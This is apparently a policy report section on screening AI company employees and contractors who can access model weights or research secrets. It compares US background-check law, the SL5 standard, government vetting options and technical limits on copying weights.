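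The act allows federal agencies to withhold such notices in some national security investigations, but private companies have no equivalent exception when they hire. Companies have more freedom to investigate a current employee they suspect of misconduct than a job applicant. An outside investigator can work without the employee's permission, and if the company punishes the employee, it needs to provide only a summary that leaves out the sources.

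Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) also applies. According to Just Security, an employer that uses an outside investigator must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization, and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

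Lyons has a point about some of what a report contains. Suppose an investigator discovers that the software company the engineer's friend runs shares an address with a front for a foreign intelligence service. If the engineer receives the report and shows it to her friend, the service may learn that somebody has identified the front. But most of a typical report concerns jobs, debts and court records, and the engineer should be able to correct mistakes in those.

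A company can avoid part of the problem by using its own investigators, since both laws mainly cover outside agencies. This is another good reason to hire former intelligence officers. California still requires the employer to give applicants copies of certain public records it collects about them, such as court judgments, unless they waived that right.

Other rules limit particular checks:

- California employers cannot ask about criminal history on an initial job application, as Mitch and colleagues note.
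- California restricts the use of credit reports in hiring but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover staff who can read model weights.
- A federal law of 1988 bars most private employers from screening applicants with a polygraph.

### National origin and citizenship

Discrimination law is probably a greater obstacle than the rules on background reports, because foreign influence is the subject a company would most want to ask about. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin or ancestry. A company that rejected every applicant with parents in China would very likely break this law. It would face less legal risk if it asked all applicants the same questions about foreign contacts and judged each person's circumstances, but a rejected applicant could still argue that the company was using foreign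 contacts as a proxy for ancestry.

The government faces less legal risk when it makes the same judgement. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have mostly refused to second-guess clearance decisions. A company that copied SEAD 4 word for word would not get this protection and might have to justify its decision to a jury.

A separate rule in the Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits most employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many green card holders. A company therefore can't reserve weight-handling jobs for citizens just because it thinks this would be safer, but it can if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas don't have the same protection against a citizenship rule, but they can still sue over discrimination based on national origin.

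Title VII also has an exception for jobs with a national security requirement, but only if the requirement comes from a program under a federal statute or executive order. A company's own security policy doesn't count, so Congress or the president would have to act before a company could rely on this exception. That need is one of the stronger arguments for a government role.

### The SL5 standard

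The most detailed public plan for private vetting comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that security specialists founded in March 2025. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, RAND's term for security that could plausibly defeat the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion.

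The standard assigns every position in the company to one of five sensitivity levels. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access, and level 5 covers the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the employee and their references.

| Level | What the company checks | What the employee must accept |
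|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private SF-86, with rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| 2 | Private SF-86 | As level 1 |
| 3 | Private SF-86 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Private SF-86 and interviews | Also giving notice of travel, and approval by two people for critical operations |
| 5 | Private SF-86 and interviews, with rescreening every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

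The company rescreens people at higher levels more often. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring reveals a problem. Only people at level 5 can enter the most protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

On paper, this is stricter in some respects than either government system. An SRA lasts up to three years, and clearance holders submit a new questionnaire every five years. But the difference between 13 and 18 months seems small given that one person can copy the weights and the other has an ordinary office job. And frequent rescreening helps only if the company learns something new each time.

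The weak point is the company's sources, which are limited to information that private employers can lawfully obtain. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, but someone who lies on a private version will usually just lose the job. The engineer would have to declare her parents, her flat and her role in her friend's company, and her former manager might mention the copied files in an interview. Her new employer would still not know whether the FBI suspected her.

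The systems administrator who secretly flew to Vienna would be harder to catch. Level 4 would require him to report his trips, much as SEAD 3 does. But the government can check such reports against travel records, which a private company doesn't have. The company would have to rely on a colleague noticing the inconsistency.

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be good enough for the threat they describe. They also have not settled how to screen foreign nationals and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard, or whether strict privacy laws in California and Illinois would let companies monitor people so closely. The web version, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, adds a second path in which the government investigates and decides. It says this would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority.

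The standard is a preliminary draft, and the goal is to let companies adopt it fully by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy at Anthropic contributed to it, but their contributions don't mean either company endorses all of it or has put it into practice.

### Voluntary help from the government

In early June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to partner with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint exercises against simulated attackers, stronger security for data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting".

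The memorandum leaves open nearly all the details of the vetting, including which staff the government would check, what it would look for, and whether foreign nationals would be eligible. It also creates no new legal power. The agencies have to work within existing law and budgets, and a company that receives no help can't sue. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the effort as voluntary in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

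The choice of officials is partly encouraging, because DCSA belongs to the War Department and the Director of National Intelligence sets the clearance rules. But the memorandum doesn't put the Attorney General or the FBI director in charge of the partnerships, although it is addressed to both. The four officials would presumably need the FBI's cooperation, because it holds some of the most useful files on suspected spies.

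The deadline was October 3, 2026. Two months later, there was no public sign of a vetting program for AI staff. This is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because both sides have reasons to keep such arrangements quiet.

The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in late September doesn't fill the gap either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these is personnel vetting, though an auditor could reasonably ask how a company chooses the people who guard its weights.

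The accord may become more relevant. The government is due to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, December 2026), and those standards could cover staff. The White House has also been considering whether to make the framework binding (*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Open Magazine).

### What government vetting could consist of

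Mitch and colleagues describe three forms of help, which differ greatly in how much they would reveal.

The simplest option is a name check. A company would submit the names of people seeking sensitive roles, and a federal agency would search security databases for ties to foreign intelligence, terrorism or serious crime. The agency would tell the company only whether each person passed. This resembles an SRA, except that no law would require the company to act on the result.

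Private employers have used similar checks. Port workers must pass identity, criminal and terrorism checks. Chemical plants had to screen their staff against a terrorism watchlist under a program that expired in 2023. The program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism, but it is hard to judge how well it worked without knowing how many of those suspicions were correct. A terrorism watchlist would also miss most spies, so a check for AI companies would need to search counterintelligence files.

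The second option is a tailored background investigation. DCSA would carry out selected parts of a clearance investigation and share its findings with the company, which would decide how to act on them. These investigations could cover foreign nationals, which makes the option attractive for AI companies. But DCSA would first need new legal authority and procedures.

The third way is to give full clearances to AI staff whose work is important to the country, even if they have no federal contract. DCSA would investigate them and enroll them in continuous vetting. This approach would be the most thorough of the three for the staff it covered, but it would exclude anyone who isn't a US citizen.

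A name check would give a company the one thing it can't get by other means, and at little cost. But a pass would not be entirely reassuring, because the FBI might let a suspect pass to avoid alerting her. Mitch and colleagues also warn that outdated or incomplete records could cause people to fail unfairly.

Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation. That would help with the problem Lyons described, since the company would have no counterintelligence report to hand over. But it might make a discrimination case harder to defend. An employer that dismissed a Chinese-born engineer on an unexplained recommendation would have little evidence to show a court. And if the agency had confused the engineer with someone else, she couldn't point out the mistake.

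Voluntary help also reaches only the companies that ask for it. A company in a hurry to hire might choose not to, and a foreign intelligence service could focus on that company.

### Clearances through classified contracts

Some AI staff can already get ordinary clearances. In May 2026, the War Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Engineers who install or maintain models on those networks may need clearances.

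Each applicant still needs an agency's sponsorship and work that requires access to classified information, and the company must qualify too. The rules are in the federal regulation 32 CFR Part 117, which governs how contractors protect that information.

First, a federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a facility clearance, a finding that the company as a whole is eligible for classified work. The company also has to appoint people to run its security and insider-threat programs. Those people and the company's most senior managers need personal clearances at the same level as the facility clearance.

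The government then reviews foreign ownership, control and influence. The company must disclose ties such as large foreign shareholdings, foreign directors, and foreign income or debts. If a foreign investor has too much influence, the government can refuse the clearance or demand safeguards. A board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified information may be enough. In more serious cases, government-approved American citizens may have to exercise the investor's voting rights. An AI company that has raised billions from a foreign state's investment fund should expect detailed questions.

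This part of the clearance system would be useful even for unclassified weights, because an investor can press a company for access without recruiting an employee. The SRA has no comparable review of a laboratory's shareholders.

A classified contract does not let a company clear everyone who guards its commercial weights. Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that a company trained for its own customers doesn't normally meet this test. Contractors must also request as few clearances as they can and may not build up a pool of cleared employees for later use, so a company couldn't give its server administrators a token classified task to get them investigated.

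As a result, cleared staff might look after a model on a classified network while uncleared staff look after the same model on the company's own servers. A foreign intelligence service would go after the copy on the company's servers. However, if the company trained a special version on classified data, the government might treat the new weights as classified.

Like the commands in the military's pathogen program, the company would normally learn that an employee is eligible but not what doubts the investigation raised. It would still benefit from the government's continuous vetting of cleared employees and from those employees' duty to report foreign contacts.

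Clearances may be more valuable for a few security managers than for the people who handle weights. Mitch and colleagues suggest clearing some company staff so that agencies can share classified intelligence with them. Anthropic asked the government in 2025 to speed up such clearances, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes a similar recommendation. A cleared security chief could learn, for example, that a foreign intelligence service was sending applicants with a particular kind of false résumé.

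The security chief would need a secure room to read the intelligence and could not repeat it to an uncleared hiring manager. Agencies can partly ease these restrictions by writing unclassified summaries that leave out the sources. Such summaries would work well for a general warning but less well for a suspicion about one person.

RAND's third option would clear weight custodians without a classified contract, and the government would probably have to change the executive order that governs clearances to allow this. At the 2023 price of $5,410 each, standard Top Secret investigations of 200 people would cost about $1.1 million, which is trivial for a leading AI company. Investigators are scarcer than money, and any time they spend on AI staff would delay other people's cases.

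### A statute modeled on the Bioterrorism Act

Congress could instead order an FBI check for anyone with access to certain weights, as it did for people with access to anthrax. It has shown some interest in AI security. The intelligence authorization legislation that ClearanceJobs discussed in 2025 directs the Director of National Intelligence to engage with AI developers and researchers, but that is much less than requiring companies to submit their employees for vetting.

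A statute would solve several of the problems above. Private employers generally can't obtain an FBI fingerprint check unless a law authorizes it, and a statute could also allow checks against the bureau's classified files. It would apply to reluctant companies as well as willing ones. If the law barred a person, the company could rely on a legal duty instead of defending its own judgement.

The workload looks manageable. The FBI already monitors more than 10,000 laboratory workers, and probably fewer people can read the weights of the most advanced models. The initial vetting would be harder and could create a backlog like the SRA's early one. Congress should limit the disruption by letting existing staff keep working while they wait for a decision.

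Deciding which models the law should cover is the difficult part. The Bioterrorism Act relies on a list of pathogens that changes slowly. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a list of named models would quickly be out of date. Mitch and colleagues propose a threshold based on the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure, but the threshold would gradually cover models that no longer matter and might miss an efficient new one. The SL5 standard lets each company designate the models that need protection. That works for a voluntary standard, but a company could escape a statute by designating nothing. Congress could set an initial threshold and let an agency adjust it.

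The law would also have to define access. The definition should clearly cover reading the model's raw weight files, but not typing questions into the model, which hundreds of millions of people do. The less clear cases are administrators who could give themselves permission to read the files, engineers whose code runs on the same servers, and technicians at an outside cloud provider. A narrow definition would miss people who could let a thief in, but a broad one might cover most of the company.

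The existing list of restricted persons would be a poor set of disqualifiers because it would bar the car thief and admit the indebted consultant in the earlier examples. Congress could keep suspected work for a foreign power as a disqualifier and tell the FBI to look into suspicious foreign payments or contacts without waiting for another agency to suspect the person. That would catch more spies but would take more time and intrude further on innocent people.

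Congress would be tempted to add Chinese and Russian nationals to the list. This would make the law simple to apply but exclude many of the researchers the companies most need.

Either model would also need rules for what happens after a refusal. The SRA rules are a reasonable starting point, since they provide for a written appeal and a judge who can read secret evidence. AI engineers may need a faster procedure than laboratory staff, because an engineer kept away from an unreleased model for six months could miss its entire development.

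Congress could also require the company to run its own reliability checks to catch agents the FBI misses. The government requires such checks for Tier 1 pathogens and nuclear plants. Nevo proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical industries, design the screening with DCSA. He cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent and says AI companies might need exceptions from employment law.

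Just Security recommends a narrower change, in which Congress would override only the procedural rules of ICRAA and similar state laws, and only for defined sensitive roles. Employees would keep their other protections. This seems the better approach, because Lyons's objection is about disclosing counterintelligence findings, which is no reason to let companies ignore errors in a credit report or discriminate by ancestry.

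### RAND's four governance options

A vetting rule would probably be one part of a wider system for AI security. Mitch and colleagues studied seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and set out four approaches for AI. The ratings in the table are theirs. The last column suggests how personnel vetting could fit into each approach.

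| Approach | Which companies it covers | Expected security | Burden on industry | Possible role for vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | A legal duty, with an FBI check |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | A condition of the sale |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low | A shared private standard, such as SL5 |
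| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that cooperate | Low | Low | Voluntary checks, as in NSPM-11 |

The ratings are informed judgements, since nobody has tried any of these systems on AI companies. The researchers don't say which system is best. They say the choice should depend on how dangerous advanced AI is and whether market pressure is enough to make companies protect it. If AI could cause catastrophic harm, they think mandatory standards may be justified.

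They discuss government vetting of AI staff under the last approach, which they expect to provide the least security. But vetting could also be part of the second approach, which looks promising because it needs no new act of Congress. The government could buy only from companies that vet everyone who can read the weights of the model they are selling, including the copy on their commercial servers. That would close much of the gap left by ordinary clearances. However, a purchasing rule could not by itself give access to the FBI's files, and some companies might choose not to sell to the government if the demands were too heavy.

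Industry certification would let AI companies help write the vetting rules. They know their own systems better than a regulator does, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. They also compete for the same engineers, so a common standard would reduce the temptation to attract recruits with lighter vetting.

AI companies would find it harder to share the names of people they had refused. If they don't share them, though, a spy turned away by one company could apply to a competitor right away. Nuclear plant operators share such names under a federal rule. If AI companies set up a similar list on their own, the Fair Credit Reporting Act might treat it as a consumer report, which would give each person on it the right to see and dispute their entry.

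## Which check suits which job in an AI company

The more harm an employee could do with their access, the more closely the company should examine them. A salesperson could leak a customer list, but an engineer who can copy the weights could give away the whole model in a single theft, and the company could not get it back. Investigating both to the same depth would mean either prying into the salesperson's life for little benefit or learning far too little about the engineer.

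Just Security proposes a graduated scheme based on this idea. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, would need a review of their foreign contacts, similar to the one in the arms export rules. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face scrutiny adapted from SEAD 4. The company would have them fill in a detailed questionnaire, weigh foreign influence, foreign preference and money problems, and keep checking them after granting access.

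RAND suggests a similar division for companies that want to stop most state-backed attacks. Everyone with access to the internal network would come under an ordinary insider-threat program. People with direct access to the weights would join something like the military's nuclear reliability program, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible.

The graduated scheme appears in an article about foreign employees, but a company should apply it to citizens too. Otherwise, the company would miss citizens with foreign ties, such as the man from Ohio who has a stake in a Shenzhen company.

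The scheme's lowest level is weaker than an SRA. A company can search published lists of people under sanctions or export restrictions, but a working spy is unlikely to be on one. For anyone with sensitive access, the company would also want the FBI to search its classified files.

### Sorting 5,000 employees

The imagined company with 5,000 staff shows how the scheme could work. RAND's benchmark for stopping criminal gangs and malicious insiders, among other measures, limits how many people can access the weights. At most 20 people can make copies, another 50 can work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and 100 can run their own code on them through a system that restricts how much data comes out.

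Suppose these groups don't overlap, and that 40 administrators and technicians could get around the controls, for example by giving themselves permission to read the files. Another 1,290 people use unreleased models or know valuable research secrets. The remaining 3,500 do neither. Apart from RAND's limits, these numbers are guesses.

| Group | People | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| **Custodians**, who can copy the weights, use the isolated network or get around the controls | 110 | A clearance-style investigation and continuous vetting |
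| **Researchers**, who use unreleased models, run code on the weights through the restricted system or know research secrets | 1,390 | An SRA-style FBI check, and an employer assessment that covers foreign contacts |
| **General staff**, such as salespeople and accountants | 3,500 | Identity, immigration status and public lists |

Only about 2% of the staff would need the deepest investigation. The custodians would also need the FBI check, so the FBI would assess 1,500 people. Sending the FBI all 5,000 names would add a lot of work and give it information about thousands of people who have no access to anything worth stealing.

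The company should sort people by what they can access, not by job title. A help-desk worker who can reset an administrator's password belongs in the same group as the custodians. An executive's assistant may read about more research secrets than most researchers do. Executives need the same checks as their staff, although an employee may find it awkward to investigate the boss.

Grading also gives the company a better option than rejecting people. For example, the engineer whose parents live abroad could use unreleased models as a researcher if she satisfactorily explained her foreign ties and the files she once copied. If she later applied to become a custodian, investigators would look much harder at where her parents live and who might threaten them. If the company refused her that job, she could still continue her career.

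A foreign intelligence service could place someone in a job that requires only a lighter check and wait for them to be promoted. The company therefore has to finish the deeper check before the new access begins. This applies even to a popular colleague of five years, because the old check didn't cover most of what matters for the new job.

### Cleaners, technicians and contractors

Some people who get closest to the servers may not be among the 5,000 because they work for other firms. A cleaner has no account on the company's systems but could photograph a whiteboard or plug in a malicious cable. RAND recommends that any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material be as secure as the company. Thiergart and colleagues would assign outside developers the same sensitivity levels as employees.

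For a cleaner, an escort is more useful than a long investigation. Under the SL5 standard, the escort must hold the highest sensitivity level and stay with the visitor the whole time, and the company must record what the visitor does. If cleaning took an hour a day, a custodian would spend about an eighth of the working day as escort. The company could reduce this time by having custodians empty their own bins.

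An SRA-style check would be a sensible addition for regular visitors. It wouldn't force a cleaner to tell a client about debts or relatives. A full clearance investigation would make little sense for a job with high turnover.

Choosing a check for data center technicians is harder, because they handle the machines all day. A technician who replaces a failed drive may be holding part of the model. If the company has encrypted the drive and keeps the key elsewhere, the technician can't read it, and an employer assessment with an FBI check may be enough. Anyone who can open running servers unsupervised should count as a custodian.

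The company may also rent its servers from a cloud provider, whose staff it can't interview. It can write vetting requirements into the contract, but it would have to trust the provider to follow them. RAND's stricter benchmark requires at least a separate room for the AI company's hardware, which would also mean fewer of the provider's staff need vetting.

### Limits on copying the weights

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the insider threat, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. Technical limits are valuable because they also work against an agent nobody suspects.

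The figure of 110 custodians applies only if the company has already restricted access. In 2024, RAND noted that many existing work practices, including the use of popular software for debugging and for studying how models work, gave people full access to the weights. If 800 of the company's researchers could read the files directly, 840 people would need a deep investigation, including the 40 administrators and technicians.

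RAND describes three ways to let researchers do their work without giving them files they can take away. The company can offer a small set of functions that its security team has reviewed, which return a model's answers or training results but not its weights. It can let researchers run any code on a server that releases data very slowly. Or it can have them work on an isolated network in a room where no one may bring storage devices in or take them out.

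The table shows how these restrictions reduce the need for deep vetting, assuming, as before, that a deep check wrongly flags 5% of loyal employees.

| Access to the weights | People who need deep vetting | Loyal people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 800 researchers can read the files | 840 | About 42 |
| RAND's limits apply | 110 | 5 or 6 |
| RAND's limits apply, and the 50 people on the isolated network switch to reviewed functions | 60 | 3 |

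If the company's foreign agents were spread evenly through its staff, cutting the number of people who can reach the files from 840 to 110 would take access away from 87% of the agents who had it, whereas the imagined deep check catches only 60%. In practice, the restrictions would achieve less, because a foreign service would concentrate on the people who still had access. But with only 110 people to check, the company could afford to investigate each one properly.

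A slow connection can prevent theft even by a researcher who has passed every check. RAND suggests allowing each researcher one gigabyte of output a month, so one person would need 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, which may not hurt the model much, would cut that to about 21 years. If all 100 researchers on the restricted system conspired, they could extract the compressed weights in two and a half months. RAND therefore recommends a firm cap on the number of accounts, and advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the files.

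RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these measures. Some thought output limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unrealistic. Which side is right probably depends on how well the restricted systems work, because a researcher who waits days for results will look for a way around the rules.

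Thiergart and colleagues propose physically limiting the connection out of the area that holds the weights, so that a thief could not send the weights out even if every other defense failed. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. The people who carry the drives and hold the keys would then be attractive targets, so they would need the closest vetting.

The company can also require two people to approve any dangerous action. Under RAND's benchmark, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new copy of the weights, and two people must approve changes to sensitive code. Thiergart and colleagues consider joint approval particularly important because private vetting is limited.

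If a deep check misses 40% of agents, a lone agent has a 40% chance of passing. If the theft requires two agents, the chance that both pass is 16%, assuming the check's mistakes are independent. But a foreign service may not need a second agent if its first has an honest colleague who approves requests without reading them. RAND's stricter benchmark makes this harder by requiring a 24-hour minimum delay on changes to the code that controls access to the weights, which gives other people time to object.

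Better hardware could shrink the group of custodians further. Confidential computing protects data inside a chip while the chip is using it, so even an administrator cannot read it. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights eighth. Thiergart and colleagues found that the AI chips on sale in early 2026 still fell short, partly because their makers did not try to protect them against physical attack. A technician with the tools to attack a chip physically therefore still needs careful vetting.

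### Secrets in researchers' heads

Limits on copying files do little to protect ideas, because a gigabyte can hold the text of roughly a thousand books and a researcher can explain an important training method in a few sentences. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts about protecting the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The experts consistently ranked human spying as the top threat, and they also worried about employees accidentally revealing too much at a conference or a party.

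A stolen method for training models more cheaply can be worth more than a stolen model. A rival with enough chips, data and skilled engineers can use the method on every model it builds afterward, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will eventually become outdated. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

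This is why the researchers in the table need more than a search of public lists, even if they never touch the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, and the vetting becomes stricter as the expected attacker becomes more capable. At the third level, the company screens recruits to sensitive jobs. At the fourth, which is meant to stop most operations by leading intelligence services, staff with the most sensitive knowledge must disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion and get permission for foreign trips. At the fifth, only people with a clearance or an equivalent check can learn certain secrets, and the company normally excludes foreign nationals. It also forbids remote work on these secrets and may require staff to live on site.

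Extending the fifth level to all 1,390 researchers would probably backfire. If a third of them were foreign nationals, about 460 people would lose access to their own work. Many would leave and take what they knew to another employer, perhaps in another country, causing much of the leak the company was trying to prevent. The company would do better to reserve such rules for a few secrets likely to stay valuable for years. Some methods lose their value within weeks because competitors discover them independently.

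Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main defense against a planted agent is to divide the company's secrets among separate groups, so that each person knows only some of them. For example, a researcher who selects training data may want to know how her choices affect a secret training method. A colleague can summarize which data work best without revealing the method. If the company split its secrets equally among ten groups, an agent in one group would learn roughly a tenth of them.

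Dividing teams this way would make research harder, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. A company that divided its teams too strictly might protect its methods but fall behind competitors whose teams talked to each other more freely. The experts mostly agreed that the division was necessary but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the disruption.

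### Arguments over an SRA-style check

The best reason to build on the SRA is that an AI company could adopt it without losing much of its workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. Those who are still Chinese citizens could pass an SRA but could not get a clearance.

The SRA's predictability would also help with recruitment, because a good engineer may not resign from her current job unless she expects to pass. A similar check would be fairly easy to require by law, since Congress has required one before.

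The SRA would clear people who have clean records but are easy to recruit, such as the indebted chip designer. Laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens must add their own assessment, and an AI company could do the same. That is a reasonable safeguard for most researchers but a weaker one for custodians, because the employer depends heavily on what the applicant admits and may badly want to fill the job.

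Supporters could also propose a longer list that covers, for example, secret payments from foreign governments. But somebody would then have to examine bank records, interview the applicant and decide whether an odd payment had an innocent explanation. The government would be doing much of a clearance investigation, without the speed and predictability that made the SRA attractive.

An SRA-style check is most useful as a minimum requirement for everyone with sensitive access. A pass would suggest that the FBI has no serious concern about the person, but it should not reassure managers much about anything else.

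### Arguments over clearances

For the 110 custodians, a clearance investigation has two large advantages. It covers foreign influence, which the SRA mostly leaves out, and it lets the government compare an applicant's answers with its own intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI developers lack access to classified information about threats.

The usual objection to clearances, that they would exclude too many people, is weaker when fewer jobs require one. If a third of the company's staff were foreign nationals, a citizens-only rule would affect about 37 of the 110 custodians. The rule would affect 280 people if 840 could read the weights, and 500 if the company also applied it to the researchers. Most of the 37 could move to a restricted system and continue their research.

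Some foreign nationals might be hard to replace. One may have designed the storage system, and a less experienced citizen could make a mistake that lets hackers in. The government could offer such people a tailored investigation instead of a clearance. If serious doubts remained, for example because investigators could not check someone's early life in China, the company should keep the person on a restricted system. This would frustrate an innocent engineer but be far less harmful than dismissal.

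The more troubling objection is that clearances would give the state power over who works at a private company. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how suddenly officials can use such power. Control over clearances would be less visible, because an official could suspend one engineer's access without announcing a policy, and the courts would rarely reconsider the decision. A government in a dispute with an AI company could delay clearances for the company's staff, and employees might become reluctant to criticize the government in public.

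Restricting access to the weights makes this problem worse in one respect. If only 20 people could copy the weights and officials suspended 10 of them, the company might struggle to release a new model. Losing 10 would cause little disruption at a company where hundreds of people had that access.

Defense contractors have accepted this arrangement for decades, as supporters of clearances can point out, but they choose to work for the government, and the secrets they protect are largely the government's. An AI company owns its weights, and most of its customers may have nothing to do with national defense.

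A better compromise would be for the government to investigate custodians and make recommendations, while the company keeps the final decision. This would protect counterintelligence findings, as Just Security intends, and also limit officials' power over the company. But a company might ignore a sound warning because it needed the engineer. For the 20 people who can copy the weights, the company could agree to suspend only that permission whenever the government objects, and to let an independent reviewer with a clearance examine the evidence. The engineer would keep the job during the review, and officials would have to justify their objection to someone outside their agency.
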